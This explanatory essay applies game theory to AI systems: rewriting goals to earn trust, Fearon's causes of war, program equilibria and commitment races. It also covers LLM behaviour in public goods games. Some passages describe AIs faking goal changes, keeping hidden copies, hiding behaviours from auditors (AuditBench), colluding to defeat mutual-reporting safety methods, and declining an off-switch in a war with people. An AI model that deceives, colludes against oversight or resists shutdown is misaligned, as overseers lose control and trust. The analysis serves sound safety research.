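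An AI can be worse off if it makes itself perfectly honest. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids just the fields if it can't tell whether the castle is strong. Suppose the AI loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. An AI that can't lie will say so when its castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the AI loses 5 on average. If everyone knows the AI might lie, it can't convey anything about the castle, so the attacker always raids the fields and the AI always loses 2.

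These changes bear on the orthogonality thesis described earlier. Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of it. The strong version is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal in every environment, while the weak version is only that each combination is possible in some environment. They reject the strong version because a more intelligent AI understands game theory better and so sees more reasons to change its goals, which makes those goals depend partly on its intelligence.

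### How much changes with more competition

An AI far more powerful than everyone around it has no such reason to change, because it doesn't need to worry about how others treat it. But it may expect to meet equals elsewhere in the universe, and its treatment of life on Earth could then show them what it values.

An AI with a few powerful peers would probably change its goals somewhat to win their trust. Suppose it starts out wanting only paperclips, has 10 units of resources, and divides them among its goals in proportion to each goal's weight. If it gives its peers' goals a weight of w, they trust it more and its resources rise to 10 + 20w, of which (1 − w)(10 + 20w) goes to paperclips. That amount peaks at 11.25 when w is a quarter and falls back to 10 when w is a half, so the AI gains by giving its peers' goals some weight, as long as it is less than half.

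Miller and colleagues expect much larger changes in what they call a hyper-competitive environment, which has four characteristics:

- Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An AI that is slightly less competitive than nearby peers dies.
- All the AIs have access to the same technology.
- They don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

In their example, each AI meets a randomly chosen AI every day, and the two play a game that resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. They can reliably cooperate only if each shows, through its utility function, that it will cooperate with a partner that shows the same. Each AI gives a fraction p of the weight in its utility function to influencing others in this way, and the remaining 1 − p to its other goals. An AI gains more resources as p increases, so if many AIs are struggling to survive, p approaches one.

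We can see why from an example with invented figures. Two AIs, A and B, compete for 20 units of resources. If they have the same p, each gets 10. Otherwise, the one with the higher p takes all 20 and the other dies. Each spends a fraction 1 − p of what it gets on its original goal, and the table gives these amounts.

| | B keeps p at 0.2 | B raises p to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps p at 0.2** | 8, 8 | 0, 14 |
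| **A raises p to 0.3** | 14, 0 | 7, 7 |

Each AI does better by raising p, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both raise it. After both have raised it, they face the same choice again. At 0.3, each spends 7 on its original goal, and one that moves alone to 0.4 would spend 12. If they can raise p by 0.01 at a time, each gains by moving alone until p reaches 0.98, where each spends only 0.2 on its original goal. Smaller steps would take p even closer to one.

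The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to keep p at 0.2. The changes work only if the AIs can partly see each other's goals, so they would have some chance of noticing a breach. But an AI might change its goals in a way that only one neighbour can see.

The argument also depends heavily on assuming that a slight disadvantage is fatal. But today's AI companies usually stay in the market after losing the lead. If an AI can fall somewhat behind and survive, it can keep more of its original goals.

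Miller and colleagues think that AIs under such pressure might all converge on nearly the same utility function, but stress that this might not happen. Suppose the two possible types are aggressive and passive. When an aggressive AI meets a passive one, the aggressive AI gets 10 and the passive one gets 2. Two passive AIs get 6 each, and two aggressive AIs lose 2 each by fighting. With these payoffs, the less common type does better on average, so the population settles at half of each.

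### How two voluntary changes can reverse a goal

An AI can also lose its original goal without such intense competition. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance. To secure each other's trust, both adopt a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third AI that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips and credibly threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

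The quantities below are invented. The last column is half the paperclips plus half the thumbtacks.

| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Alliance | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| War with the third AI | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Adopting the third AI's goals | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The paperclip maximiser joins the alliance because it expects 60 paperclips instead of 40. When the third AI appears, the maximiser judges its threat by the alliance's shared goal and gives in, because giving in scores 50 and refusing scores 20. Both changes looked like improvements when the maximiser agreed to them, but they leave it with no paperclips and a utility function that counts paperclips as bad.

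It could have prevented this by adding a clause, when it joined the alliance, that it would never accept a further change that left it worse off by its original goal. Giving in to the third AI would mean 0 paperclips instead of 20, so it would refuse. If the third AI could read the clause, it might see that the threat was useless and not make it.

But the thumbtack maximiser has a reason to dislike the clause. By its original goal, giving in would be worth 100 thumbtacks and war only 20, so its partner's refusal could leave it with 80 fewer. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of meeting such an AI, the clause makes the alliance worth 8 thumbtacks less to it. It might ask for more than half the weight in return. Miller and colleagues add that others will trust an AI less if its past goals have made its present ones easier to change. A partner wants to know that the AI will keep valuing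 thumbtacks.

The clause doesn't stop the race to raise p. An AI that refuses to match its rival's increase dies and makes no more paperclips, so matching is better than refusing even by its original goal. Each increase therefore satisfies the clause, although together the increases destroy nearly all the value.

Unlike that race, an alliance can leave the total support for a goal unchanged. When the two AIs each adopt half of the other's goal, the AI that started with paperclips cares less about them, but the total weight on paperclips across both AIs stays the same. Miller and colleagues call this "conservation of preferences" and accept that it counts somewhat against their main conclusion.

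### How well others can read an AI's goals

These changes would win trust only if others could see them. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could show its code, or that a group of AIs could submit to a program that reveals only their utility functions. Even an AI that tried to hide its goals would reveal something about them through its actions.

The goals of current AIs are harder to read than this suggests, because developers train language models instead of writing a utility function into their code. Identifying those goals requires looking inside the model as well as observing its behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) notes that a model's answers on a test of power-seeking behaviour don't establish that it has a corresponding internal goal, or that it would behave the same way elsewhere.

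Researchers can do some of this for short tasks. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model lists of two to four operations to program, such as checking whether a list contains any palindromes. They studied its attention heads, which bring information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing. From 122 of these heads, they could identify the next operation in plain language about 90 per cent of the time, three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model began to write it. When they transplanted the signal from these heads into a program in another language, the model usually wrote that operation there, which is good evidence that the signal guides what the model does.

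When the model had to infer a rule from examples instead of reading an instruction, the method identified the rule only 36 per cent of the time on average. The experiments also suggest that the model keeps rereading the task description as it writes, rather than carrying a goal forward. When the researchers made a larger set of attention heads read a different description, the model switched to the new operation about 94 per cent of the time. A rival that could read these signals would learn what the model was about to do, but not what it would do later under different instructions.

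*PRISM* (2026) describes a method for training one model to read a whole list of current instructions and prohibitions from another model's internal activity. This could be useful when the prompt doesn't show what is guiding a model, but current instructions are not the same as lasting goals.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model can hide something. In *AuditBench*, they trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing them. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model. This success rate rose to 58 per cent with the best tool, which had another model write varied passages for the model under investigation to continue. Tools that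 looked inside the models did less well. For the models that were hardest to investigate, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

Suppose a partner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI has genuinely changed its goals. Suppose also that an inspection catches 58 per cent of fakes and never wrongly accuses an honest AI. If the AI passes, the chance that the change is genuine rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42), or about 70 per cent. If the inspection catches only 22.2 per cent of fakes, the chance rises to 56 per cent. A partner that needed to be 80 per cent sure would refuse to deal in both cases.

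This calculation is only illustrative, because AuditBench measured how often an investigator identified a planted behaviour, not how often it could verify a change of goals. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A superintelligence might do much better, but it might also be inspecting another superintelligence, which could hide its goals better than these models did. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally in training.

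### Fake changes and cheaper promises

An AI would usually serve its current goals best by convincing others that it had changed them when it hadn't. Others should expect this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. An AI might also change its goals sincerely but hide a virus that will later change them back. Once it has new goals, it will want to find and remove any such virus, and Miller and colleagues point out that the resources this takes make the original change less worthwhile. An AI that people can restore from a backup creates a similar problem, because it could show its partners a changed copy and keep an unchanged one elsewhere.

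The ability to rewrite goals can damage trust. An AI that expects to deal with the same partners again may keep its promises to protect its reputation. But if it can cheat someone and then win back everyone's trust by visibly rewriting its goals, it has less to lose by cheating. If an AI refuses to make itself honest, others may also take that as a sign of dishonesty, just as they might distrust someone who declined a perfect truth serum before a business deal.

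An AI often won't need to change its goals. In the game with Alice, it could deposit 5 units with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. Breaking the promise would then be worth 5 and keeping it 6, just as before, but the arrangement would end with the deal, whereas a permanent change of goals could affect the AI's choices long after Alice had been paid. The deposit requires a third party that both sides trust and that can tell whether the AI has paid. Changing goals is most useful when no such party exists, provided the partner can still read the new goals.

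### Goals that change through selection

Competition can change which goals are common even if no AI rewrites its own goals. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. One group uses everything it has to expand and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other spends some of its resources on helping people and grows by 9 per cent. After 100 years the helpful AIs have about 29 per cent of all resources, and after 500 years they have about 1 per cent.

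In 2023, Dan Hendrycks discussed how natural selection might act on AIs. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, questions the common fear that competition among AIs would leave them with no values except expansion. He argues that severe competition produced kindness and friendship in humans because groups that cooperated did better than individuals who fought. Anger and envy also helped, by leading people to punish those who took advantage of others. Competition also hasn't made all organisms alike, because when one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it.

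He thinks cooperative values are likely to evolve only among agents that have roughly equal power, can gain from cooperating, and deal with each other repeatedly while remembering who cheated. He thinks their computing power must also be limited, since rules such as "do not steal" are simple substitutes for working out when stealing would benefit them. AIs might communicate better and remember more than people do, which would favour cooperation. But an AI that could always calculate the best moment to betray a partner would have less use for such rules.

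Selection and deliberate change could therefore favour similar traits. Miller and colleagues note that, other things being equal, we would rather have an ally who gives 51 per cent of their weight to not betraying friends than one who gives 50. A high p could mean that an AI cares a great deal about keeping faith with its allies. But an AI checks a deliberate change against its present goals, while selection involves no such check. The clause that saved the paperclip maximiser would not stop faster-growing AIs from displacing it.

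Either process mainly rewards goodwill towards those who can help or retaliate, and people may be unable to do either. Beren suggests aligning as many AIs as possible with human values, so that they can band together against those that aren't aligned. They might have to do this early, because if the helpful AIs in the growth example started with 80 per cent of all resources, they would lose their majority after about 150 years.

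## Why bargains between AIs fail and what could make them hold

An AI that rewrites its goals to win trust usually gives up part of what it wanted. It would do better to keep its goals and make a bargain that holds for some other reason. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why rational states sometimes fail to make such bargains. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later applied his account to conflict between AIs, and Goldstein to conflict between AIs and people.

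Fearon asks why rivals fight when a peaceful split would leave both better off. Suppose A and B are about to fight over a prize worth 1. A has a 0.7 chance of winning, and fighting would use up resources worth 0.1 to each side. A then expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a fight, and B expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. These add up to only 0.8, so any peaceful split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both. Nash's bargaining rule would give A 0.7. In general, both sides can accept any share for A between its chance of winning minus the resources it would use up in a fight and its chance of winning plus the resources B would use up. A stronger AI can demand a larger share, but its strength alone doesn't give it a reason to fight.

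The result assumes that neither side likes gambling. Suppose that each AI's utility is the square of its share, that each has an even chance of winning, and that fighting still lowers each one's utility by 0.1. A fight is then worth 0.4 to each, so each needs a share of at least 0.63 to do as well without fighting, and no split satisfies both. The result also assumes that the AIs can divide the prize. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because the parties can make side payments or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts. A peaceful coin toss for the whole prize would also be better than fighting for the AIs that like gambling, since it is worth 0.5 to each. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

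### What each side hides

Fearon finds two main reasons why bargaining fails. The first is that the parties have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose that, in the original example, A thinks its chance of winning is 0.95 and B thinks A's chance is 0.7. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, so A will demand at least 0.85 and B will concede at most 0.8. No deal is acceptable to both whenever A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than 0.2.

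Rational parties with a common prior could remove such a disagreement by sharing their evidence. They may not be able to share it honestly, however. Suppose A is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.9 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.5 chance. A knows which it is and B doesn't. A strong A will accept no less than 0.8, and a weak A will accept 0.4. B has two sensible offers:

- If B offers 0.8, A always accepts and B keeps 0.2.
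- If B offers 0.4, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.6, but a strong A fights and B expects 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. On average B gets 0.3.

B therefore offers 0.4 and accepts a 50 per cent risk of war. A strong A would like to tell B that it is strong, but a weak A would say the same thing to get the larger offer, so B can't rely on the claim. A strong A could try to prove its strength, but Fearon notes that a state that reveals how it plans to win may make the plan less likely to work. An AI that proved its strength by revealing a flaw in its rival's software would have the same problem, because the rival could then fix the flaw.

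Having many rivals can make this worse. Fearon argues that a state may fight a war it would otherwise avoid in order to look tough to others. Suppose fighting B leaves A 0.1 worse off than making a concession, but persuades each of five other rivals to demand 0.03 less. A fights because the 0.15 it gains from its reputation exceeds the 0.1 it loses against B.

*War Is in the Error Term* replies that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads. This fits the example with strong and weak types, where B's uncertainty makes war possible but A's actual type determines whether it happens. An observer who could predict A's type could have told B and removed the uncertainty.

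### Deals that the stronger side won't keep

Fearon's second cause is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to fighting but at least one would later gain by breaking it. This can lead to war even if both sides know everything about each other.

Suppose a prize of 1 becomes available in each of ten periods, and the winner of a war controls all the prizes that remain. If the laggard fights now, it expects 0.2 a period, or 2.0 in all, and the leader expects 0.6 a period, or 6.0. A peaceful deal that gave the leader 7 prizes and the laggard 3 would be better for both. But from the second period on, the leader will be strong enough to leave the laggard nothing, so the most it can credibly offer is the whole of the first prize, worth 1.0. The laggard therefore fights now, although both know the war will waste resources worth 2.0.

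The leader doesn't need to become overwhelmingly strong for this to happen. If its chance of winning rises from 0.7 to only 0.8, the laggard could still expect 0.1 a period from fighting later, so the leader will keep offering it that much. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 to the laggard, still less than 2.0. Fearon points out that a declining party in this position fights because of the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

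His own model has no final period. Each party values a prize in the next period at δ (delta) times the same prize now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Let p₁ be the leader's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance from the next period on, and c the laggard's cost of fighting, which it pays once. The laggard attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

If p₁ is 0.7 and c is 0.1, a laggard with a δ of 0.9 attacks if the leader's chance will rise above 0.78. If δ is 0.99, a rise above 0.71 is enough. Patient AIs would therefore be more inclined to start preventive wars, because they give more weight to the later periods, when they will be weak.

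A gradual rise in the leader's chance of winning is less dangerous than a sudden one. With δ at 0.9, a jump from 0.7 to 0.94 leads to war. If the chance rises to 0.77, then 0.85, then 0.94, the leader can keep the peace by giving the laggard more than nine tenths of the prize at each step, and it still does better than by fighting.

Commitment also fails if striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.85 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does, and, as before, fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A will refrain from attacking only if its peaceful share is at least 0.75, and B only if A's share is at most 0.65. No split satisfies both conditions. Fearon compares the parties to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't deter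 either of them, because the victim can't retaliate. The Lag-Attack-Defense model describes the same situation, since a successful attack permanently disables the victim.

### Whether AIs would face these problems

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect both causes of failure to operate between AIs. Each AI would have private information about its abilities and about what it would concede. As they argue earlier, a leader could also accept a laggard's concessions and attack anyway. If capabilities grow at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning stays the same or rises, and the laggard's concessions make a later attack more attractive.

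They acknowledge that a leader might keep a bargain if it gained enough from trade. Suppose a deal gives the leader 0.7 of each prize, and its chance of winning a fight has risen to 0.95. Attacking is now worth 0.85 a period after subtracting losses from fighting, so the leader will keep the deal only if trade with the laggard adds at least 0.15 a period. If the leader were certain to win, trade would have to add at least 0.2.

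Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make an exception for AIs that people design to tell the truth and keep bargains, but they say such AIs would not be expected-utility maximisers. That claim is too strong, because the AI that made itself dislike breaking its promise to Alice was still maximising expected utility. The argument therefore depends on what AIs want and what others can verify about them, as well as on their rationality.

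Goldstein thinks war is especially likely between people and AIs of roughly human power. Test scores don't translate into a probability of military victory, there has been no earlier war between people and AIs to learn from, and people may be so sure that machines are docile that they consider their own victory certain. AI capabilities may also increase quickly and in jumps, which the calculation above suggests is the more dangerous pattern. Some compromises would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch, for example, would be weaker in every later negotiation.

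His third concern is how far a war would escalate. In one of his examples, each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side limits itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by limiting the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies often expect each other to respect obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no territory or civilians, so people could not offer to spare them in return for AIs sparing human ones.

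Some of this applies less to conflict between AIs. Two AIs might both have data centres, backups and copies, so they would have similar things to spare. They might also estimate each other's abilities better than people do. Shifts in power would still be a problem, because one AI could improve faster than another.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, which would reduce uncertainty, and capping their growth, which would slow the shift in power. He also recommends giving AIs property and contract rights so that both sides gain more from peace. Fearon mentions that a rising state may prevent an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. A leading AI could similarly transfer computing hardware to the laggard. In the ten-period example, if the transfer kept the leader's future chance of winning below about 0.79, the laggard would no longer need to fight.

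The main reply to this pessimism is that AIs may be able to make commitments that states can't. An AI could, in principle, show its rival the program that will make its future decisions, while a government can't prove what its successors will do.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz studied this possibility in 2004. In his model, each player writes a program to play a game on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. Theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

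In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against anything else, both programs cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the first player gets at most 1 instead of 3, so neither has a reason to change. Unlike cooperation based on correlated choices, this works for causal decision theorists too, because changing one's program causes the other program to defect.

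An exact match is a fragile test, because two programs that behave identically would defect against each other if one contained an extra space. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, therefore study programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour. One of these, DUPOC, defects unless it finds a proof within a set length that the other program will cooperate with it. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DUPOC.

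Two copies of DUPOC will cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem states that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Here, the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove that both cooperate. The programs then find that proof and cooperate.

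CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other if they can search far enough, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than DUPOC. The reasoning is the same as for DUPOC, since a proof that both defect would make them both defect. A CUPOD that checks only proofs of up to 10 characters cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

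Real AIs might see only part of each other's workings. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models programs that receive a probability distribution over what the opponent might be, instead of its exact code. In its Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation to last in equilibrium. It also increased cooperation in a model of evolution where successful programs become more common.

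These experiments used simple programs and didn't compare AIs with states. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to prove in general that such a model will keep a bargain. An AI would also have to show that the code it disclosed is the code it runs, and that it won't replace that code after its rival has made concessions. If an AI could do all this, the commitment problem in the ten-period example would disappear. The leader could run a program that gives the laggard 0.3 of every prize, and both would do better than if they fought.

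People might not welcome such commitments. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between AIs mainly as a danger, because some safety methods rely on one AI to criticise or report another. If the two can verify each other's promises, they can also agree to stay silent.

### Building a successor together

Two AIs that can't trust each other might jointly design a third to take over their resources and carry out the bargain. They would need to check only this shared program, instead of each other's whole design. The third AI could divide each prize 70 to 30 for all ten periods, and the leader's growing strength wouldn't matter because the leader would no longer control the resources.

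The handover is the dangerous part of the deal. If each AI holds 50 units of power and one transfers everything to the successor first, the other can keep its own 50 and try to seize the rest. They could instead take turns transferring one unit at a time, so that neither is ever more than one unit ahead. Once each has transferred a third of its power, the successor is as strong as either of them. Once each has transferred half, it is as strong as both together and may be able to enforce the rest of the deal.

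Each AI would also need to make sure that the other hadn't hidden a preference in the successor or kept a secret copy of itself. As with the mergers described earlier, a third AI left out of the deal would have a reason to prevent it and might attack before the handover was complete.

### Making failed bargains less costly

The AIs might instead agree only to make a failure less harmful. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to do this called a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change to the players' strategies that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The players don't have to agree in advance on who should get more.

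Suppose two AIs send delegates to divide a prize of 1. Each delegate can insist on 0.7 or settle. If only one insists, that delegate gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. If both settle, they get 0.5 each. If both insist, they fight and get 0.1 each. In the equilibrium where both delegates behave alike, each insists half the time, so they fight a quarter of the time and each AI expects 0.4.

The AIs could agree to replace the fight with a peaceful arrangement that gives each of them 0.4. If the delegates respond to this change, insisting becomes the better choice for each whatever the other does, so both always insist and each AI still expects 0.4. The AIs should therefore tell their delegates to bargain as though a clash would still lead to a fight. The delegates then clash a quarter of the time, as before, and each AI's expectation rises to 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.475.

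This works only if each AI can confirm that the other's delegate has the agreed instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) examines commitments that others can verify after the event. Verifying them then may be easier than inspecting a delegate beforehand. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that "renegotiate". Each has a default strategy, and if the defaults would lead to a wasteful result, the programs switch to a result that is better for both.

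The AIs may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. Replacing the fight with a split of 0.6 and 0.2 would also leave both better off, but each AI would want the 0.6. If they can't agree, a clash between their delegates will still lead to a fight worth 0.1 to each AI, which is less than even the smaller share of the split.

### Racing to commit first

The ability to make binding commitments can cause conflict as well as prevent it. In the game with delegates, if one AI visibly commits to insisting on 0.7 before the other has chosen, the other does best to settle for 0.3, because a fight would give it only 0.1. Both therefore want to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents that care only about consequences may commit as early as possible, before thinking carefully, and that the results can be disastrous.

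Suppose that if both AIs race, there is a 40 per cent chance that they commit before noticing each other and end up fighting. Otherwise, each is equally likely to commit first. Each AI's expected share is then 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. The table gives A's expected share.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **A races** | 0.7 | 0.34 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true of B. So both race and each expects 0.34, although each could expect 0.5 if both waited. Waiting becomes the better response to a racing rival only if the chance of a collision is above 50 per cent.

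An AI might discourage its rivals from racing to commit first by committing never to reward a commitment made to exploit it. But a rival may have committed already, or may make the same kind of commitment and disagree about what counts as exploitation. The AIs could also agree that commitments become binding only after a delay, during which they can withdraw them. That would give them time to notice that their commitments conflict, although they might then race over who withdraws first.

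Superintelligences might find a better solution. A forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, originally argued that an AI could avoid a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author added that the argument might have a fatal flaw. The remaining, weaker claim is that the proposed method could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

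### Cooperation in larger groups

So far, each bargain has had two parties. Economists often study larger groups with a public goods game, which could represent AIs that share the work of maintaining a power grid. Each of n AIs has 1 unit each round and can contribute it or keep it. The total contributed is multiplied by r, which is more than 1 but less than n, and divided equally among all n AIs. If they all contribute, each gets r. If one keeps its unit while the others contribute, it gets 1 + r(n − 1)/n, which is more than r. If nobody contributes, each gets 1.

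Suppose they all contribute until somebody defects, after which nobody contributes again. A defector gains 1 − r/n in the round when it defects and then loses r − 1 in every later round. If each AI values the next round at δ times the present one, contributing is at least as good as defecting when

1 − r/n ≤ (r − 1) × δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

The required δ rises with n but never exceeds 1/r. If r is 1.5, the required δ is 0.33 for two AIs, 0.63 for ten, and below 0.67 for any number. Group size alone therefore doesn't rule out cooperation between patient AIs. Patience made a declining laggard more likely to attack, but it helps here because a defector in this game can't disable the others and escape punishment.

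The formula assumes that everyone notices a defection at once, but detection gets harder as the group grows. In a group of two, one defection cuts the other AI's payment from 1.5 to 0.75. In a group of 100, it lowers everyone else's payment only to 1.485, a drop they might easily mistake for an ordinary fluctuation. The last column below assumes a 1 per cent chance per round that the group wrongly concludes that a given AI has defected.

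| Number of AIs | Required δ | Others' payment after one defection | Average rounds until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.35 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 1.485 | 1.6 |

If one false alarm ends all cooperation, 100 AIs will seldom cooperate for more than a few rounds, however patient they are. Being slower to punish would prevent some false alarms but would also let some defectors escape. With δ at 0.9, an AI that defects in every round still ends up worse off if its chance of being caught each round is at least 6 per cent in a group of two, 19 per cent in a group of ten and 22 per cent in a group of 100. A large group therefore doesn't need a very high detection rate, but it may need to monitor individual contributions instead of relying on the total. A group that can identify the defector can also exclude it and continue cooperating.

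### How language models behave in these games

People usually contribute 40 to 60 per cent of what they have in the early rounds of public goods games and less later, according to *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026). *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, become free riders in these games. In theory, that is the best strategy for a selfish player who expects no later rounds. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that more capable AIs may make such problems worse because they can exploit a shared resource faster. Its example is rival booking systems that reserve tables they may not need, leaving restaurants fully booked but half empty.

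In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 played ten rounds with a multiplier of 3. The experiment varied whether contributions were public, whether the agents knew when the game would end, and whether none, 10 per cent or 20 per cent of the group were "anchor" agents. It ran each combination three times, for 108 games in total. The paper describes the apparent alignment of such groups as an illusion, so high contributions wouldn't be good evidence that the same models would cooperate elsewhere.

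The rules also made lasting cooperation unusually valuable. Agents contributed a share of their accumulated wealth, so full cooperation would triple everyone's wealth in every round. An agent that started with 10 tokens would then finish with 590,490, compared with 37 if it defected in the first round and nobody contributed again. In the game with constant stakes, the same multiplier would bring each agent only 30 tokens a round.

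To deter defection, agents must also respond to it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies language models in a collective-risk dilemma, where everyone may suffer a loss if the group contributes too little. Its agents cooperated without adapting, as the title indicates. Such agents may do well among themselves, but a rival that noticed they didn't adapt could stop contributing without losing anything.

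Researchers have used groups of different sizes, but this doesn't isolate the effect of size. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used groups of three and gave every agent a full record of what each member had done, which makes detection perfect. The groups of ten in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* played under different rules, and in some of their games contributions were anonymous. *Cooperative Profiles* comes closer to a direct comparison by letting each player contribute to a pool shared with its own small group or to one shared by all ten players. But contributions were multiplied by 2 in the small pool and by 1.5 in the large one, so players may prefer the small pool for its higher multiplier rather than its size.

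A clearer test would change only the number of agents, keeping the multiplier, models and instructions the same, and then repeat the games with imperfect records of who had contributed. If the calculations above apply to language models, group size should matter much more when the records are imperfect.
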